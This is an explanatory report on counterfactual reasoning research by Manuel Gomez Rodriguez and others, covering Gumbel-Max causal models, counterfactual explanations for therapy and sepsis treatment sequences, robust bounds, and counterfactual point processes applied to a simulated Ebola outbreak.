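# Manuel Gomez Rodriguez on counterfactual reasoning in sequential decision making

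## How can a model say what would have happened?

Manuel Gomez Rodriguez is a computer scientist who heads the Human-Centric Machine Learning group at the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems (MPI-SWS) in Germany. His current project is on counterfactual reasoning, the study of how past events might have gone otherwise. The European Research Council is funding it with about 2 million euros over five years, according to MPI-SWS's *Manuel Gomez-Rodriguez awarded ERC Consolidator Grant*. One of the project's aims is to "help humans learn from their own past decisions" in fields such as medicine, according to the summary published by CORDIS, the European Union's research portal. In CORDIS's *AI just needs a little of that human touch*, he rejects the view of machine learning as a replacement for human decision makers.

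A doctor reviewing the record of a patient who died may ask whether another drug on the second day would have saved her. The record shows only what happened, so any answer has to come from a model, and that model must contain more than the statistics that are enough for treating the next patient. Gomez Rodriguez and his co-authors have mostly used one such model, the Gumbel-Max structural causal model. They have built methods on it for finding the few decisions worth changing in a past episode, estimating which events an intervention would have prevented, and predicting what another expert would have said.

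### Structural causal models and the three steps

A structural causal model (SCM) is a set of equations, one per variable. Each equation computes its variable from that variable's direct causes and a noise variable, which stands for all unobserved influences on the outcome. The causes and the noise together fully determine the outcome, so all the randomness comes from the noise.

Tutorial slides from MPI-SWS give an example in which a robot treats half of all patients, chosen at random. One patient in a hundred has a rare condition, which is the noise variable. Patients with the condition go blind only if they are treated, and all other patients go blind unless they are treated. If a doctor overrides the robot and treats everyone, 1% of patients will go blind. This is an interventional prediction, which concerns what would happen in a new case if a variable were set to a chosen value. If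 a treated patient has gone blind, that patient must have the condition and would have kept their sight without the treatment. This is a counterfactual prediction, which concerns what would have happened in a case already observed if something had been different and the noise had stayed the same. Treatment is still the right policy for the next patient, even though it was the wrong choice for this one.

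The calculation has three steps, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl named abduction, action and prediction:

1. Infer the noise from what happened. Only a patient with the rare condition goes blind after treatment, so this patient has it.
2. Change the action. Replace the equation for the treatment with "no treatment".
3. Recompute the outcome, using the inferred noise.

An observation often reveals only part of the noise. Tsirtsis (2025), in *Strategic and counterfactual reasoning in AI-assisted decision making*, a doctoral thesis that Gomez Rodriguez supervised, gives the example of an office worker who wakes early on 90% of days and eats breakfast on 90% of those days. If the worker does both, the day is productive with probability 0.9; otherwise it never is. If the employer offers free breakfast, the chance of a productive day is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. But for a past day on which the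 worker woke early, skipped breakfast and got nothing done, the chance with free breakfast would have been 0.9, because we know the worker woke early but have no information about whether meetings or emergencies would have spoiled the day anyway.

Medical care usually involves many decisions in a row, and the standard model for these is the Markov decision process (MDP). At each step, the decision maker takes an action, such as giving a dose, in the current state, such as a set of vital signs. The next state follows with a probability that depends only on the current state and action. Each pair of state and action earns a reward, and the outcome of an episode is the sum of its rewards. An MDP is enough for planning the care of future patients, but it can't be used to answer a counterfactual question because it contains no noise to carry over from the real episode into the imagined one.

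Tsirtsis, De and Gomez Rodriguez (2021), in *Counterfactual Explanations in Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, therefore rewrite the MDP as an SCM:

Sₜ₊₁ = g(Sₜ, Aₜ, Uₜ)

Here S is the state, A the action and U the noise at step t. From each recorded step, they infer which noise values could have produced the recorded next state, then run those values through g again with a different action or starting state. The different starting state matters because changing Monday's dose leaves the patient in another condition on Tuesday, when even the recorded dose may work differently. They assume that the noise variables are independent of each other, so that no hidden factor influenced both the doctor's choices and the patient's course.

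### Why data do not settle the answer

The difficulty is choosing g. Suppose two drugs each cure half of the patients who take them, and a patient took the first drug and stayed ill. Whether the second would have cured her depends on which g we choose.

Perhaps a single coin governs both drugs, so that either one works on heads and neither works on tails. Her coin landed tails, so the second drug would also have failed. Perhaps there are two coins that always land on opposite sides, so that every patient responds to exactly one of the drugs. Then the second drug would certainly have cured her. Or perhaps the two coins are independent, and the second drug would have had a 50% chance of curing her. All three mechanisms predict that half the patients in each arm of a clinical trial will recover, however large the trial. They differ only in how the two outcomes are paired within one patient,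 and nobody can observe both outcomes for the same patient in the same circumstances.

Several causal models fit the same data but give different counterfactual answers. This problem is called non-identifiability, and neither a larger dataset nor a randomised experiment would help.

Some candidate mechanisms look less sensible than others. Oberst and Sontag (2019) start from this observation in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*. They take four possible outcomes with probabilities (0.25, 0.25, 0.3, 0.2) under the action taken and (0, 0.25, 0.25, 0.5) under an alternative. For each action, one simple mechanism lays the outcomes end to end along a line from 0 to 1, each with a length equal to its probability, and uses the same random point to pick the outcome. If the point fell on outcome 2 under the action taken, it falls on outcome 3 under the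 alternative, even though the alternative makes outcome 3 less likely and leaves outcome 2 equally likely. Swapping outcomes 3 and 4 on the line changes the counterfactual answer to outcome 4 without changing any of the probabilities.

For questions with two outcomes, epidemiologists already used an assumption, called monotonicity, that rules out such results. Under monotonicity, a change that makes an outcome more likely never prevents it in a case where it would have occurred anyway. If a drug raises the survival rate, nobody who survived without the drug would have died with it. The assumption can't be tested, but it is often plausible, and it determines the counterfactual probabilities.

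### The Gumbel-Max model

Oberst and Sontag extend the rule to any number of outcomes and call the extension counterfactual stability. Write pᵢ for the probability of outcome i under the action taken and qᵢ for its probability under the alternative. Suppose outcome i occurred. An SCM satisfies counterfactual stability if, for every other outcome j,

qᵢ/pᵢ ≥ qⱼ/pⱼ implies that the counterfactual probability of j is 0.

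The observed outcome can give way only to one whose probability has grown relative to it. With two outcomes, counterfactual stability implies monotonicity.

They then offer a mechanism that obeys the rule. The Gumbel-Max SCM adds noise to the log-probability of each outcome and picks the largest sum:

Y = argmaxⱼ { log P(Y = j | X = x) + gⱼ }

Here X stands for the causes of Y, and each gⱼ is an independent draw from the Gumbel distribution, computed as −log(−log u) from a number u drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. With this noise, each outcome is selected with exactly its own probability, so the mechanism can reproduce any MDP with discrete states. Economists have long used the same formula to describe how consumers choose among products. Stability follows because the noise stays fixed in the counterfactual, so the outcome can change from i to j only if the log-probability of j rises relative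 to that of i.

One way to apply the three steps is to draw many sets of noise values, keep those under which the observed outcome wins, swap in the new probabilities and count how often each outcome now wins. Oberst and Sontag also give a faster method that draws the winning sum first and then the others below it, so it discards no draws.

A small case shows the size of the effect. The figures are an original calculation for illustration, not a published result. A patient's illness can turn out mild, moderate or severe, with probabilities (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) under the treatment given and (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) under the alternative. This patient's illness was severe. For the illness to be severe under both treatments, the noise for "severe" must exceed the noise for each other outcome by enough to win both times. Working out the probability of that event, and dividing by the probability of what happened,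 gives a general formula. The observed outcome i persists with probability

1 / Σₖ max(pₖ, pᵢqₖ/qᵢ)

which here is 1 / (1.25 + 0.75 + 0.5) = 0.40. Integrating over the noise gives the rest: about 0.46 for mild and 0.14 for moderate. A fresh patient on the alternative treatment would face a severe illness with probability 0.2, so the knowledge that this patient fared badly doubles the figure.

One can run the same calculation under weaker assumptions to see how much of this comes from the probabilities, how much from stability and how much from the Gumbel noise.

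| Alternative treatment | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh patient | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| This patient, Gumbel-Max SCM | 0.46 | 0.14 | 0.40 |
| This patient, any SCM that obeys stability | 0 to 0.60 | 0 to 0.60 | 0.40 |
| This patient, any SCM that fits the data | 0 to 1 | 0 to 0.60 | 0 to 0.40 |

Stability fixes the chance of a severe illness at 0.40 but barely constrains the chance of a mild one. The 0.46 chance of a mild illness comes from the Gumbel noise alone.

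The Gumbel-Max model settles non-identifiability by assumption. Oberst and Sontag state that no data can distinguish their mechanism from another with the same probabilities. Tsirtsis and colleagues also acknowledge the problem, and restrict themselves to Gumbel-Max models to avoid it. Their remark that the model lets them "reliably estimate" a counterfactual outcome holds only for a reader who already accepts the mechanism. The two drugs have equal cure rates, so under the Gumbel-Max SCM the same patients respond to both, and the second drug had no chance of curing the patient whom the first one failed. That is reasonable if the drugs are two versions of one compound, but hard to defend if they act on the body in unrelated ways.

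The probabilities can also be wrong, as Oberst and Sontag show with a simulator of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They estimated an MDP from 1,000 simulated patients while hiding two variables from it, blood glucose and diabetes, and used it to derive a treatment policy. The new policy scored higher than the one that had produced the data, both on two standard evaluation methods and on the average over counterfactual episodes, but it did worse in fresh simulations. The individual counterfactuals were still useful. In about a tenth of the episodes, the patient had died but, according to the model, would most likely have been saved by the new policy. In one of these, the new policy would have stopped treatment while the patient's glucose was dangerously low, a flaw that a doctor with the full chart could spot.

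### Bounds in place of a single answer

Haugh and Singal (2022), in *Counterfactual Analysis in Dynamic Latent-State Models*, object to counterfactual stability itself. They argue that whether it is appropriate depends on the application, and that using it requires justification from knowledge of that field. It can also allow counterfactuals that it was seemingly designed to exclude. In their example, a patient's outcome can be bad, better or best, with probabilities (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) without treatment and (0.2, 0.2, 0.6) with it. Suppose doctors know that the treatment never makes an individual worse off, and consider an untreated patient whose outcome was "better". Stability allows a counterfactual in which treatment moves this patient to "bad", because treatment lowers the probability of "better" by a third and leaves that of "bad" unchanged, making "bad" more likely relative to "better".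 With these numbers, the Gumbel-Max equation gives about a 6% chance that treatment would have had this effect, which the doctors know to be impossible.

Haugh and Singal also object to choosing a single mechanism when many are possible. Oberst and Sontag had left open whether any model other than the Gumbel-Max SCM satisfies stability in general, and Haugh and Singal show that others do. Lorberbom and colleagues generalised the Gumbel-Max mechanism in 2021, but according to Haugh and Singal, they also choose a single mechanism, the one that minimises the variance of the estimate.

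Haugh and Singal instead search all the mechanisms that fit the data and report the lowest and highest answers. In their example, a woman died of breast cancer after her insurer wrongly refused to pay for routine scans, and a court wants to know the probability that she would have lived had the scans gone ahead. The true course of the disease is hidden, so they first sample 100 courses consistent with her record. They then treat the unknown pairing of real and counterfactual outcomes as a set of variables, require it to match the known probabilities, and use an optimisation program to find her lowest and highest chances of survival.

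They compare two histories. In one, the patient has a negative scan, goes one to four years without another, and then dies with the cancer undiagnosed. Her chance of survival with regular scans is always above 0.85, and the bounds lie within about 10 percentage points of each other. Assuming stability narrows the gap to about 5 points, and assuming that better care never leads to a worse outcome narrows it to about 1. In the other history, a late scan finds invasive cancer and treatment begins, but the patient dies in the next six-month period. Death that soon under treatment has a probability of about 0.01, which suggests an aggressive cancer. Here the lower bound is close to 0, and the bounds are wide until further assumptions tighten them.

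A court could use the answer for the first patient without assuming any particular mechanism. For the second, it would learn that the verdict depends on medical assumptions that the data do not supply, which a single number from a Gumbel-Max SCM would not have shown. Computing the bounds in full would involve more than 10⁴¹ variables, which Haugh and Singal reduce to 16,124 by ruling out medically impossible transitions.

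Tsirtsis, a member of Gomez Rodriguez's group, acknowledges that SCMs are not counterfactually identifiable in general. He also notes that the work assumes no hidden factor influences both decisions and outcomes, and that it has not yet been tested in trials with human experts. As a possible remedy, he suggests asking experts to predict how recorded cases would have gone under other treatments, and fitting the model to those predictions as well as to the data. This would align the model with expert intuition, but nobody can check that intuition against outcomes that did not occur.

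## Which few decisions, made differently, would have improved the outcome?

A doctor looking back on a bad outcome wants to know which one or two decisions mattered, and an alternative treatment plan with twenty differences from the real one would not tell her. Tsirtsis and colleagues therefore let the user set a limit k and search for a counterfactual explanation, which they define as an alternative action sequence that differs from the observed one in at most k actions and would have given a better outcome.

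### How the search works

The search starts from an MDP and one recorded episode. For each step t, Tsirtsis and colleagues use 1,000 draws of the inferred Gumbel noise to estimate Pₜ(s′ | s, a), the probability that the patient would have moved from state s to state s′ under action a, given what happened at that step. Each step has its own noise and therefore its own table of probabilities.

They then add a counter to the state. The pair (s, l) means that the patient is in state s and that l actions so far have differed from the record. Taking the recorded action leaves l unchanged, and any other action raises it by one.

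The best choices follow by working backwards from the last step. Let h(s, r, c) be the highest average reward obtainable over the last r steps, starting in state s with at most c changes left. If T is the length of the episode, the current step is t = T − r, and h(s, r, c) is the larger of two quantities:

- R(s, aₜ) + Σ Pₜ(s′ | s, aₜ) h(s′, r − 1, c), the value of keeping the recorded action aₜ
- the maximum, over all other actions a, of R(s, a) + Σ Pₜ(s′ | s, a) h(s′, r − 1, c − 1), the value of spending one change now

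Here R is the reward and the sums run over all next states s′. When c = 0, only the recorded action is available, and when r = 0, the value is zero. The last entry, h(s₀, T, k), is the average outcome of the best policy from the real starting state s₀.

With n states, m actions, T steps and at most k changes, the table has about nTk entries. Filling each entry requires comparing m actions, with a sum over n next states for each action, so the running time grows as O(n²mTk). For 5 states, 11 actions, 20 steps and 3 changes, that is about 16,500 elementary operations. More than 1.1 million action sequences are possible with at most 3 changes.

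An example invented for this report shows how the recursion works. A patient is in a good state (reward 1) or a bad state (reward 0) at each of three time steps. In the observed data, the patient is in the bad state at every step, and the action is always x. The probability of staying in the bad state is 0.8 under x and 0.4 under y, and the probability of moving from the good state to the bad state is 0.08 under either action.

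This patient stayed in the bad state under x, so the chance that she would have stayed there under y is 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. If she had been in the good state, her chance of relapse would have been 0.08/0.8 = 0.1. If she had been in the bad state and received x, as she actually did, she would certainly have stayed there. With only two states, stability alone determines these figures.

If the doctor may change only one decision, the best one to change is the first. Giving y at the first step has a 0.5 chance of putting the patient in the good state at the second step, and a patient in that state has a 0.9 chance of staying there for the third, so the average reward is 0.5 × (1 + 0.9) = 0.95. Waiting until the second step can improve only the last state, for an average reward of 0.5.

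With two changes allowed, the doctor again starts with y. If it works, she goes back to the recorded action. If it fails, she gives y again, which adds 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and brings the total to 1.2.

The result is a policy, a rule that chooses each action based on how the imagined episode unfolds, because no single sequence of actions is best in every case. A fixed plan to give y twice would also score 1.2 here, but only because y is no riskier than x in the good state. If y caused relapse from the good state with probability 0.4 in new patients, the fixed plan would score 1.0 and the policy would still score 1.2.

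The recursion maximises the average outcome over all possible realisations of the counterfactual episode, so a single realisation can still turn out badly. Tsirtsis and colleagues nevertheless describe the policy as providing the optimal explanation on every one. In their data on real patients, a few had a small chance of a worse outcome under the policy than the one on record.

In simulated episodes with 20 states, 10 actions and 20 steps, the average gain rose with k, the maximum number of actions that could be changed. The gain was larger in relative terms when the transitions were more random. More randomness also led to many more distinct explanations as k grew, so Tsirtsis and colleagues recommend keeping k small.

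### What the therapy records showed

The real data came from a clinical trial that compared hypnotherapy with cognitive behavioural therapy for mild to moderate depression. Tsirtsis and colleagues used the 73 patients who received cognitive behavioural therapy and attended at least 10 of up to 20 weekly sessions. The states are five levels of depression severity, based on the total score of a nine-item questionnaire that patients filled in at each session. The actions are 11 session themes, including cognitive restructuring, in which patients examine and test their automatic thoughts, and behavioural activation, which focuses on pleasant activities and daily structure. The reward runs from 1 for severe depression to 5 for none. The search could only use a theme at severity levels where a therapist in the data had tried it.

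With three changes allowed, the average counterfactual outcome was more than 3% better than the recorded one for only 20% of patients, and allowing more changes hardly helped. Tsirtsis and colleagues conclude that most therapists' choice of themes was almost optimal in retrospect.

They examine one patient with an average gain of 9.5%. Across 1,000 simulated alternatives, the changes clustered around three sessions, starting with one when the patient had begun to worsen after a period of recovery. The policy consistently replaced some cognitive restructuring with behavioural activation. A clinical psychologist who had co-authored the trial found this sensible, because cognitive restructuring is very hard to apply when symptoms are severe and therapists often use behavioural activation instead. Her comment supports the general rule behind the recommendation, but it can't show that this patient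 would have improved.

A small average gain is not enough to support the conclusion about the therapists. The gain can't be negative, because the policy can always repeat the recorded sessions, so only its size is informative. It could also be small because the model has too little data to tell the themes apart. At most 1,387 transitions are spread over 55 combinations of severity and theme, or about 25 for each. The same patients supplied both the estimated dynamics and the decisions under review, and chance errors in the estimates tend to inflate the gain, because the search picks whichever theme happened to look best.

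Hidden confounders could distort the result in either direction. A therapist who learns that a patient is going through a divorce may choose a theme for that reason. If such patients do badly whatever the theme, the model will count their poor outcomes as an effect of the theme.

The comparison with random changes does favour the therapists. Random changes made the average outcome worse, and more so as k grew, which suggests that the choice of theme matters. However, for this comparison Tsirtsis and colleagues allowed combinations of severity and theme that did not appear in the data. For those combinations, the model relied only on its prior assumption, under which a patient at a middle severity level is as likely to get worse as to get better. The random policy may have done badly partly because it included them.

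### From severity levels to vital signs

Five severity levels are a coarse summary, and many medical measurements vary continuously. In *Finding Counterfactually Optimal Action Sequences in Continuous State Spaces*, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez (2023) replace the Gumbel-Max model with a bijective SCM, in which only one noise value could have produced each recorded transition. Each alternative action sequence therefore leads to exactly one counterfactual episode. Different bijective SCMs can fit the same data and still give different counterfactuals, so the experiments use a narrower class in which each vital sign has its own noise term. In this class, a patient whose blood pressure came out at the 90th percentile under the treatment given would also have come out at the 90th percentile under any other. The search becomes harder, because each state now depends on all the earlier actions and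 there is no finite table to fill in. Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez prove that the problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. They use A* search, which repeatedly extends the partial sequence with the highest sum of reward so far and an optimistic estimate of the reward to come. If similar patients with the same treatment and the same noise develop similarly, the estimate is never too low and the search is guaranteed to end with the best sequence.

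Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez applied the method to 15,992 intensive-care patients with sepsis, whose records list vital signs and doses every four hours. The actions are 25 combinations of intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure), and the outcome is an organ-failure score summed over the stay. With three changes allowed, the median improvement was 5%. For 176 patients, about 1%, it was at least 15%. In one case with an improvement of 19.9%, the alternative treatment used more fluids early on and replaced some later fluids with vasopressors. They describe this example as "purely anecdotal". They again interpret the low median as a sign that most clinicians chose nearly optimally. The sample is some 200 times larger than in the therapy study, but a larger sample does not remove confounding. Doctors may give more vasopressors to patients who look sicker than their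 charts suggest, and the model would then underestimate the drugs' benefit. A more modest use of the method is to pick out the 176 cases for experts to review.

In 2021, Tsirtsis and colleagues called for a user study that would show the explanations to the experts who had made the decisions. Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez still listed such a study as future work in 2023, and Tsirtsis's 2025 thesis reported no trials with human experts. The psychologist's comment on one patient is the only expert judgement in the two papers.

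### When the alternative drifts away from the record

Small changes early in an episode can lead to states very different from the recorded ones. Once the policy has made all the changes it is allowed, it must repeat the recorded actions whatever state the patient is in. A patient who would have recovered by Wednesday therefore still gets the drug the doctor gave when, in the recorded episode, that patient was dying. Kazemi, Lally and colleagues (2024) raise this objection in *Counterfactual Influence in Markov Decision Processes*, along with the more serious one that the recorded episode can stop having any influence on the imagined one.

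In the Gumbel-Max model, observing an outcome changes what we know about the noise of only those outcomes that were possible at that step. If the imagined patient has reached a state where the only possible outcomes are ones that were impossible at the observed step, we know no more about their noise than we would for a patient we had never observed. The counterfactual probabilities then equal the ordinary transition probabilities, and the answer is an interventional prediction about patients in general.

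Kazemi and colleagues exclude any action that might lead to a state from which the alternative path can't return to the record's influence within a set window of steps. They then test how much this restriction limits the possible improvement. In a simulated grid, an agent had fallen into a dangerous square at step 3 of an 11-step episode. No permitted alternative did better until the window reached seven steps, when the agent could reach the goal. In the sepsis simulator that Oberst and Sontag used, a three-step window was enough to find the best alternative for a patient who was still in treatment at the end. For a patient who died, only a much looser restriction allowed a better outcome. People most want explanations for deaths, but in this simulator the record provided the least information about the good alternatives to a death.

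The therapy model gives every transition at least a tiny probability, so the record can't lose its influence completely, but it can lose nearly all of it. Severity in that model rarely moves by more than one level between sessions, so if a patient would have been three levels better off than in reality, almost none of the likely next states from that level are also likely from the patient's actual level.

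### Policies that hold under more than one causal model

All of these calculations also depend on the chosen SCM. In the two-state case above, changing the first decision to y yields 0.95. If we drop the stability assumption, causal models with the same transition probabilities give anything from 0.95 to 1.5. Haugh and Singal addressed this by reporting bounds, but computing bounds by optimisation becomes impractical in a large MDP because the number of constraints grows exponentially.

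Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2026) prove in *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes* that for an MDP without hidden confounders the optimisation reduces to short formulas. They keep the stability rule and add another: an outcome that was possible but did not occur can't become more likely in the counterfactual than it would be without the observation. The Gumbel-Max model breaks this rule. In their example, a step could have led to states 0, 1 or 2 with probabilities 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, and it led to state 1. From another starting state, the probabilities are 0.4 for state 0 and 0.6 for state 2. The Gumbel-Max model raises the chance of state 2 to 0.65, although the observation gives no obvious reason to favour it. Under the added rule the chance stays at 0.6, and with no assumptions it could be anything from 0 to 1.

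Lally and colleagues use the bounds to compute a robust policy, the one with the best average reward under the least favourable causal model the bounds allow. They compare it with the Gumbel-Max policy in five simulated environments, using 100 random episodes in each. The table shows the average reward each policy would earn in its own worst case, and the average distance between the lower and upper bounds on a counterfactual probability.

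| Environment | Width of bounds | Robust policy, worst case | Gumbel-Max policy, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, fairly predictable moves | 0.08 | 346 | 304 |
| Grid, unpredictable moves | 0.55 | −81 | −230 |
| Sepsis simulator | 0.14 | 1,660 | −85 |
| Frozen lake (navigation) | 0.31 | 37 | 3 |
| Aircraft control | 0.18 | −99 | −221 |

The robust policy has the best worst case by construction, so only the size of its advantage over the Gumbel-Max policy is informative, and in the sepsis simulator that advantage is large. An explanation that looks good under the Gumbel-Max model can be poor under another model that fits the same data. But the robust policy is cautious and often stays close to the recorded actions. In a simulated sepsis episode that ended in catastrophe, the Gumbel-Max policy did better on average. The formulas are also 4 to 251 times faster than sampling Gumbel noise.

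These bounds still assume that the transition probabilities are known. In October 2026, Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti dropped that assumption as well in *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties*. They estimate a confidence interval for each transition probability and derive bounds that cover every MDP within the intervals and every causal model that obeys their two rules. They also fix a target outcome and look for the fewest changes that would reach it on average even in the worst case, rather than fixing k and looking for the best outcome.

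The number of decisions that would have to change depends on the target outcome. In one grid episode that ended in a fire, changing one decision avoided the fire in most of the imagined episodes, but none of them reached the goal. With two changes, over 60% reached it. The Gumbel-Max model often underestimated the number of changes needed, so a doctor who relied on it might conclude that one different decision would have been enough when the data don't support that.

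This protection requires a lot of data. In the more predictable grid, the guaranteed average reward of an improved policy was 249 with known probabilities, 241 with estimates from a million simulated episodes, and 183 with estimates from 10,000. The therapy study had 73 episodes. If 10 of the 25 or so transitions for one severity level and theme led to improvement, a 95% confidence interval for the chance of improvement would run from about 0.21 to 0.61, without accounting for uncertainty about the causal model.

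## Which events would an intervention have prevented?

People fall ill at irregular times, so an epidemic doesn't divide into numbered steps as an MDP does. A government that closed businesses too late may want to know which infections an earlier closure would have prevented. Ordinary epidemic models predict only the average course of an outbreak under a given policy. Noorbakhsh and Gomez Rodriguez (2022), in *Counterfactual Temporal Point Processes*, use the Gumbel-Max model to ask what a policy would have changed in a particular outbreak.

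### Events in continuous time

A temporal point process is a random sequence of events in continuous time. Its intensity λ(t) is the momentary rate of events, so the probability of an event in a very short interval dt is λ(t)dt.

In a Poisson process, the intensity can vary with time but doesn't depend on earlier events. Customers arriving at a café are a fair example, since noon is busier than three o'clock but one arrival doesn't cause the next. In a Hawkes process, each event raises the intensity for a while. Messages in a group chat behave like this, because a message draws replies, which draw replies of their own. The intensity of a linear Hawkes process is

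λ(t) = μ + α Σ g(t − tᵢ)

Here μ is the rate of spontaneous messages, and the sum runs over all earlier messages, sent at times tᵢ. The function g describes how a message's influence fades, and α is the strength of that influence.

### Accepting and rejecting events

Lewis' thinning algorithm is a standard way to simulate a Poisson process with intensity λ(t). It proposes events at a constant rate λmax, which must be at least as high as λ(t) ever gets, and accepts each proposal with probability λ(t)/λmax. The accepted events then have intensity λ(t).

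Noorbakhsh and Gomez Rodriguez turn the accept-or-reject step into a Gumbel-Max SCM with two outcomes. To apply it, they need the rejected proposals as well as the accepted ones, but real data contain no rejections. Nobody records the infections that almost happened. The missing proposals come from the superposition theorem, under which the intensities of independent Poisson processes add up when the processes are merged. All proposals together have intensity λmax and the accepted ones have intensity λ, so the rejected ones must have intensity λmax − λ. The procedure for a new intensity λ′ is then:

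1. Simulate rejected proposals at rate λmax − λ and add them to the recorded events.
2. For each proposal, infer the noise from its acceptance or rejection.
3. Decide each proposal again with the same noise and the new acceptance probability, λ′/λmax.

Under monotonicity, lowering the intensity from λ to λ′ cannot turn a rejected proposal into an event, so every counterfactual event must be one of the observed events. The acceptance probability drops from λ/λmax to λ′/λmax, so an observed event remains with probability λ′/λ.

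If the intensity rises, every observed event stays. The extra events must come from the rejected proposals, each of which becomes an event with probability (λ′ − λ)/(λmax − λ). Rejected proposals arrive at rate λmax − λ, so new events arrive at rate λ′ − λ. In both cases, the answer doesn't depend on λmax. It doesn't depend on the shape of the Gumbel distribution either, because each proposal has only two outcomes.

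In an example made up for this report, λ = 2 events per hour, λmax = 4, and 26 events occurred in ten hours, six more than expected.

- With λ′ = 1, each observed event survives with probability 1/2, which leaves 13 on average. A fresh ten-hour period would have 10.
- With λ′ = 3, all 26 events stay. About 20 rejected proposals each become events with probability (3 − 2)/(4 − 2) = 1/2, for an average total of 36. A fresh period would have 30.

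Raising λmax to 8 would triple the number of rejected proposals but cut the conversion probability to 1/6, so the total would still be 36.

Raising the intensity adds the same number of events on average whatever the record contains, so the percentage increase should be larger in histories with few events. Noorbakhsh and Gomez Rodriguez found this in synthetic data. When they raised one peak in the intensity by about 50%, the number of events in the period of interest rose by up to about 60% in histories with few events and up to about 40% in histories with many.

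### When events trigger other events

The procedure doesn't carry over directly to a Hawkes process, because the alternative intensity depends on the alternative history, which is what the algorithm generates. The maximum intensity is therefore unknown in advance, so no value of λmax is guaranteed to be high enough.

Noorbakhsh and Gomez Rodriguez avoid this problem by splitting the process into families. One family contains the spontaneous events, which arrive at rate μ. Every event also starts a new family, whose intensity αg(t − tᵢ) depends only on the time since that event. Each family is a Poisson process with a known maximum intensity.

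The record doesn't show which message answered which, so the algorithm assigns each message a source at random, in proportion to how much each possible source contributes to the intensity. Suppose a message arrives at noon, when spontaneous messages contribute 1 per hour to the intensity, a message from 11:50 contributes 0.6 and one from 11:30 contributes 0.4. The noon message then has a 50% probability of being spontaneous, a 30% probability of being a reply to the 11:50 message and a 20% probability of being a reply to the 11:30 message.

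The algorithm then goes through the observed events in chronological order. If an event survives, the algorithm applies the Poisson procedure to its family. If the event disappears, so do the observed events assigned to it and everything they triggered. An event that is new in the counterfactual has no observed family, so the algorithm simulates its offspring from scratch.

In one synthetic experiment, Noorbakhsh and Gomez Rodriguez simulated 1,000 histories and drew 100 counterfactuals for each. They changed only α, the strength of the triggering.

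| Observed history | Average events observed | α raised from 1 to 1.44 | α lowered from 1 to 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few events (0 to 9) | 5.04 | +115% | −11% |
| Many events (25 to 59) | 36.17 | +216% | −21% |

The same intervention had about twice the relative effect on the busy histories, the reverse of the pattern in the Poisson experiment. At least for the decrease, this may be because busy histories are likely to contain more replies, including replies to other replies. Spontaneous events always survive a cut in α, but a reply survives this cut with probability 0.75, and a reply to a reply with probability 0.75² ≈ 0.56.

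When α rises, the number of counterfactual events also varies widely around its average. With α = 1.44, each event triggers 1.44 others on average, given unlimited time, so a chain can grow without limit. Some histories with at most 9 observed events had counterfactuals with more than 200.

### The Ebola experiment

Noorbakhsh and Gomez Rodriguez also applied a version of the algorithm to a model of the 2013–2016 Ebola epidemic in Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone. They built a contact network of 8,000 people, spread over 55 districts in proportion to population. An infected person can infect their contacts until they recover or die, after 11.4 days on average. They tuned the links between districts so that the basic reproduction number, the average number of people one case infects at the start of an outbreak, matched the World Health Organization's estimates of 1.71, 1.83 and 2.02 for the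 three countries.

They analysed a simulated outbreak, placing six initial infections in the districts where the first real cases occurred and generating the rest from the fitted model. They then drew 20 counterfactual outbreaks for each setting, and repeated this five times for the contact restrictions.

In the first set of interventions, people reduce their contacts once the number of active infections reaches a threshold. At every threshold, cutting everyone's contacts by just 5% was more effective than sealing off the worst-hit district and halving contacts inside it. Lower thresholds led to fewer infections in fewer districts.

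The second set concerns vaccination. With less than 20% of people vaccinated, even a vaccine that was 90% effective could not reduce infections by more than 70%. With more than 80% vaccinated, a vaccine that was only 60% effective reduced them by more than 95%.

A simple calculation without counterfactuals is consistent with this last result. Vaccinating 80% of people with a 60% effective vaccine cuts transmission by about 48%, which lowers the three reproduction numbers to 0.89, 0.95 and 1.05. An outbreak dies out when its reproduction number is below 1. The counterfactual method is meant to add detail about one outbreak, such as which districts would have escaped it.

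The epidemic version doesn't hold everything except the intervention fixed. Its published pseudocode draws new recovery times, so a patient who was ill for 20 days in the original outbreak may recover after five in the counterfactual one.

Researchers can also compute a counterfactual for a simulated outbreak more directly, by reusing the simulator's random numbers, which are known. Epidemiologists already do this. Kaminsky, Keegan and colleagues (2019), in *Perfect Counterfactuals for Epidemic Simulations*, point out that comparing two independent sets of simulations can make an effective measure look harmful, because outbreaks vary so much by chance. *Rapid antigen testing as a reactive response to surges in nosocomial SARS-CoV-2* describes a similar approach for simulated COVID-19 outbreaks in care institutions, removing every transmission from people whom staff would have isolated because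 of testing. Noorbakhsh and Gomez Rodriguez's method is most useful for records of real outbreaks, where the noise is unknown, but the Ebola experiment did not use such a record.

With real records, the user has to supply both intensities, including the one the intervention would have produced. *Uncovering Causal Relation Shifts in Event Sequences under Out-of-Domain Interventions* (2025) notes that the method makes counterfactual predictions but does not detect how an intervention changes the causal relations between events. If closing schools changes who infects whom, the user must already know that. Small errors in a model's parameters can also make its counterfactual estimates badly wrong even when its estimates of what happened are accurate, as Aalaila, Großmann and colleagues (2025) show for chaotic systems in *When Counterfactual Reasoning Fails*.

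Noorbakhsh and Gomez Rodriguez concede that neither observation nor experiment can validate their counterfactual predictions. They defend monotonicity as "an intuitive assumption" that may be realistic in some settings, and argue that the results could help epidemiologists think through past decisions. They leave a user study with epidemiologists and a test of how far the results depend on the choice of SCM to future work.

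### Prevented or only delayed?

Großmann, Mukherjee and Vollmer (2024) address the second of these questions in *Peculiarities of Counterfactual Point Process Generation* by comparing several standard ways of simulating a point process. These methods all produce the same distribution of event sequences, but each corresponds to a different SCM and gives different counterfactuals.

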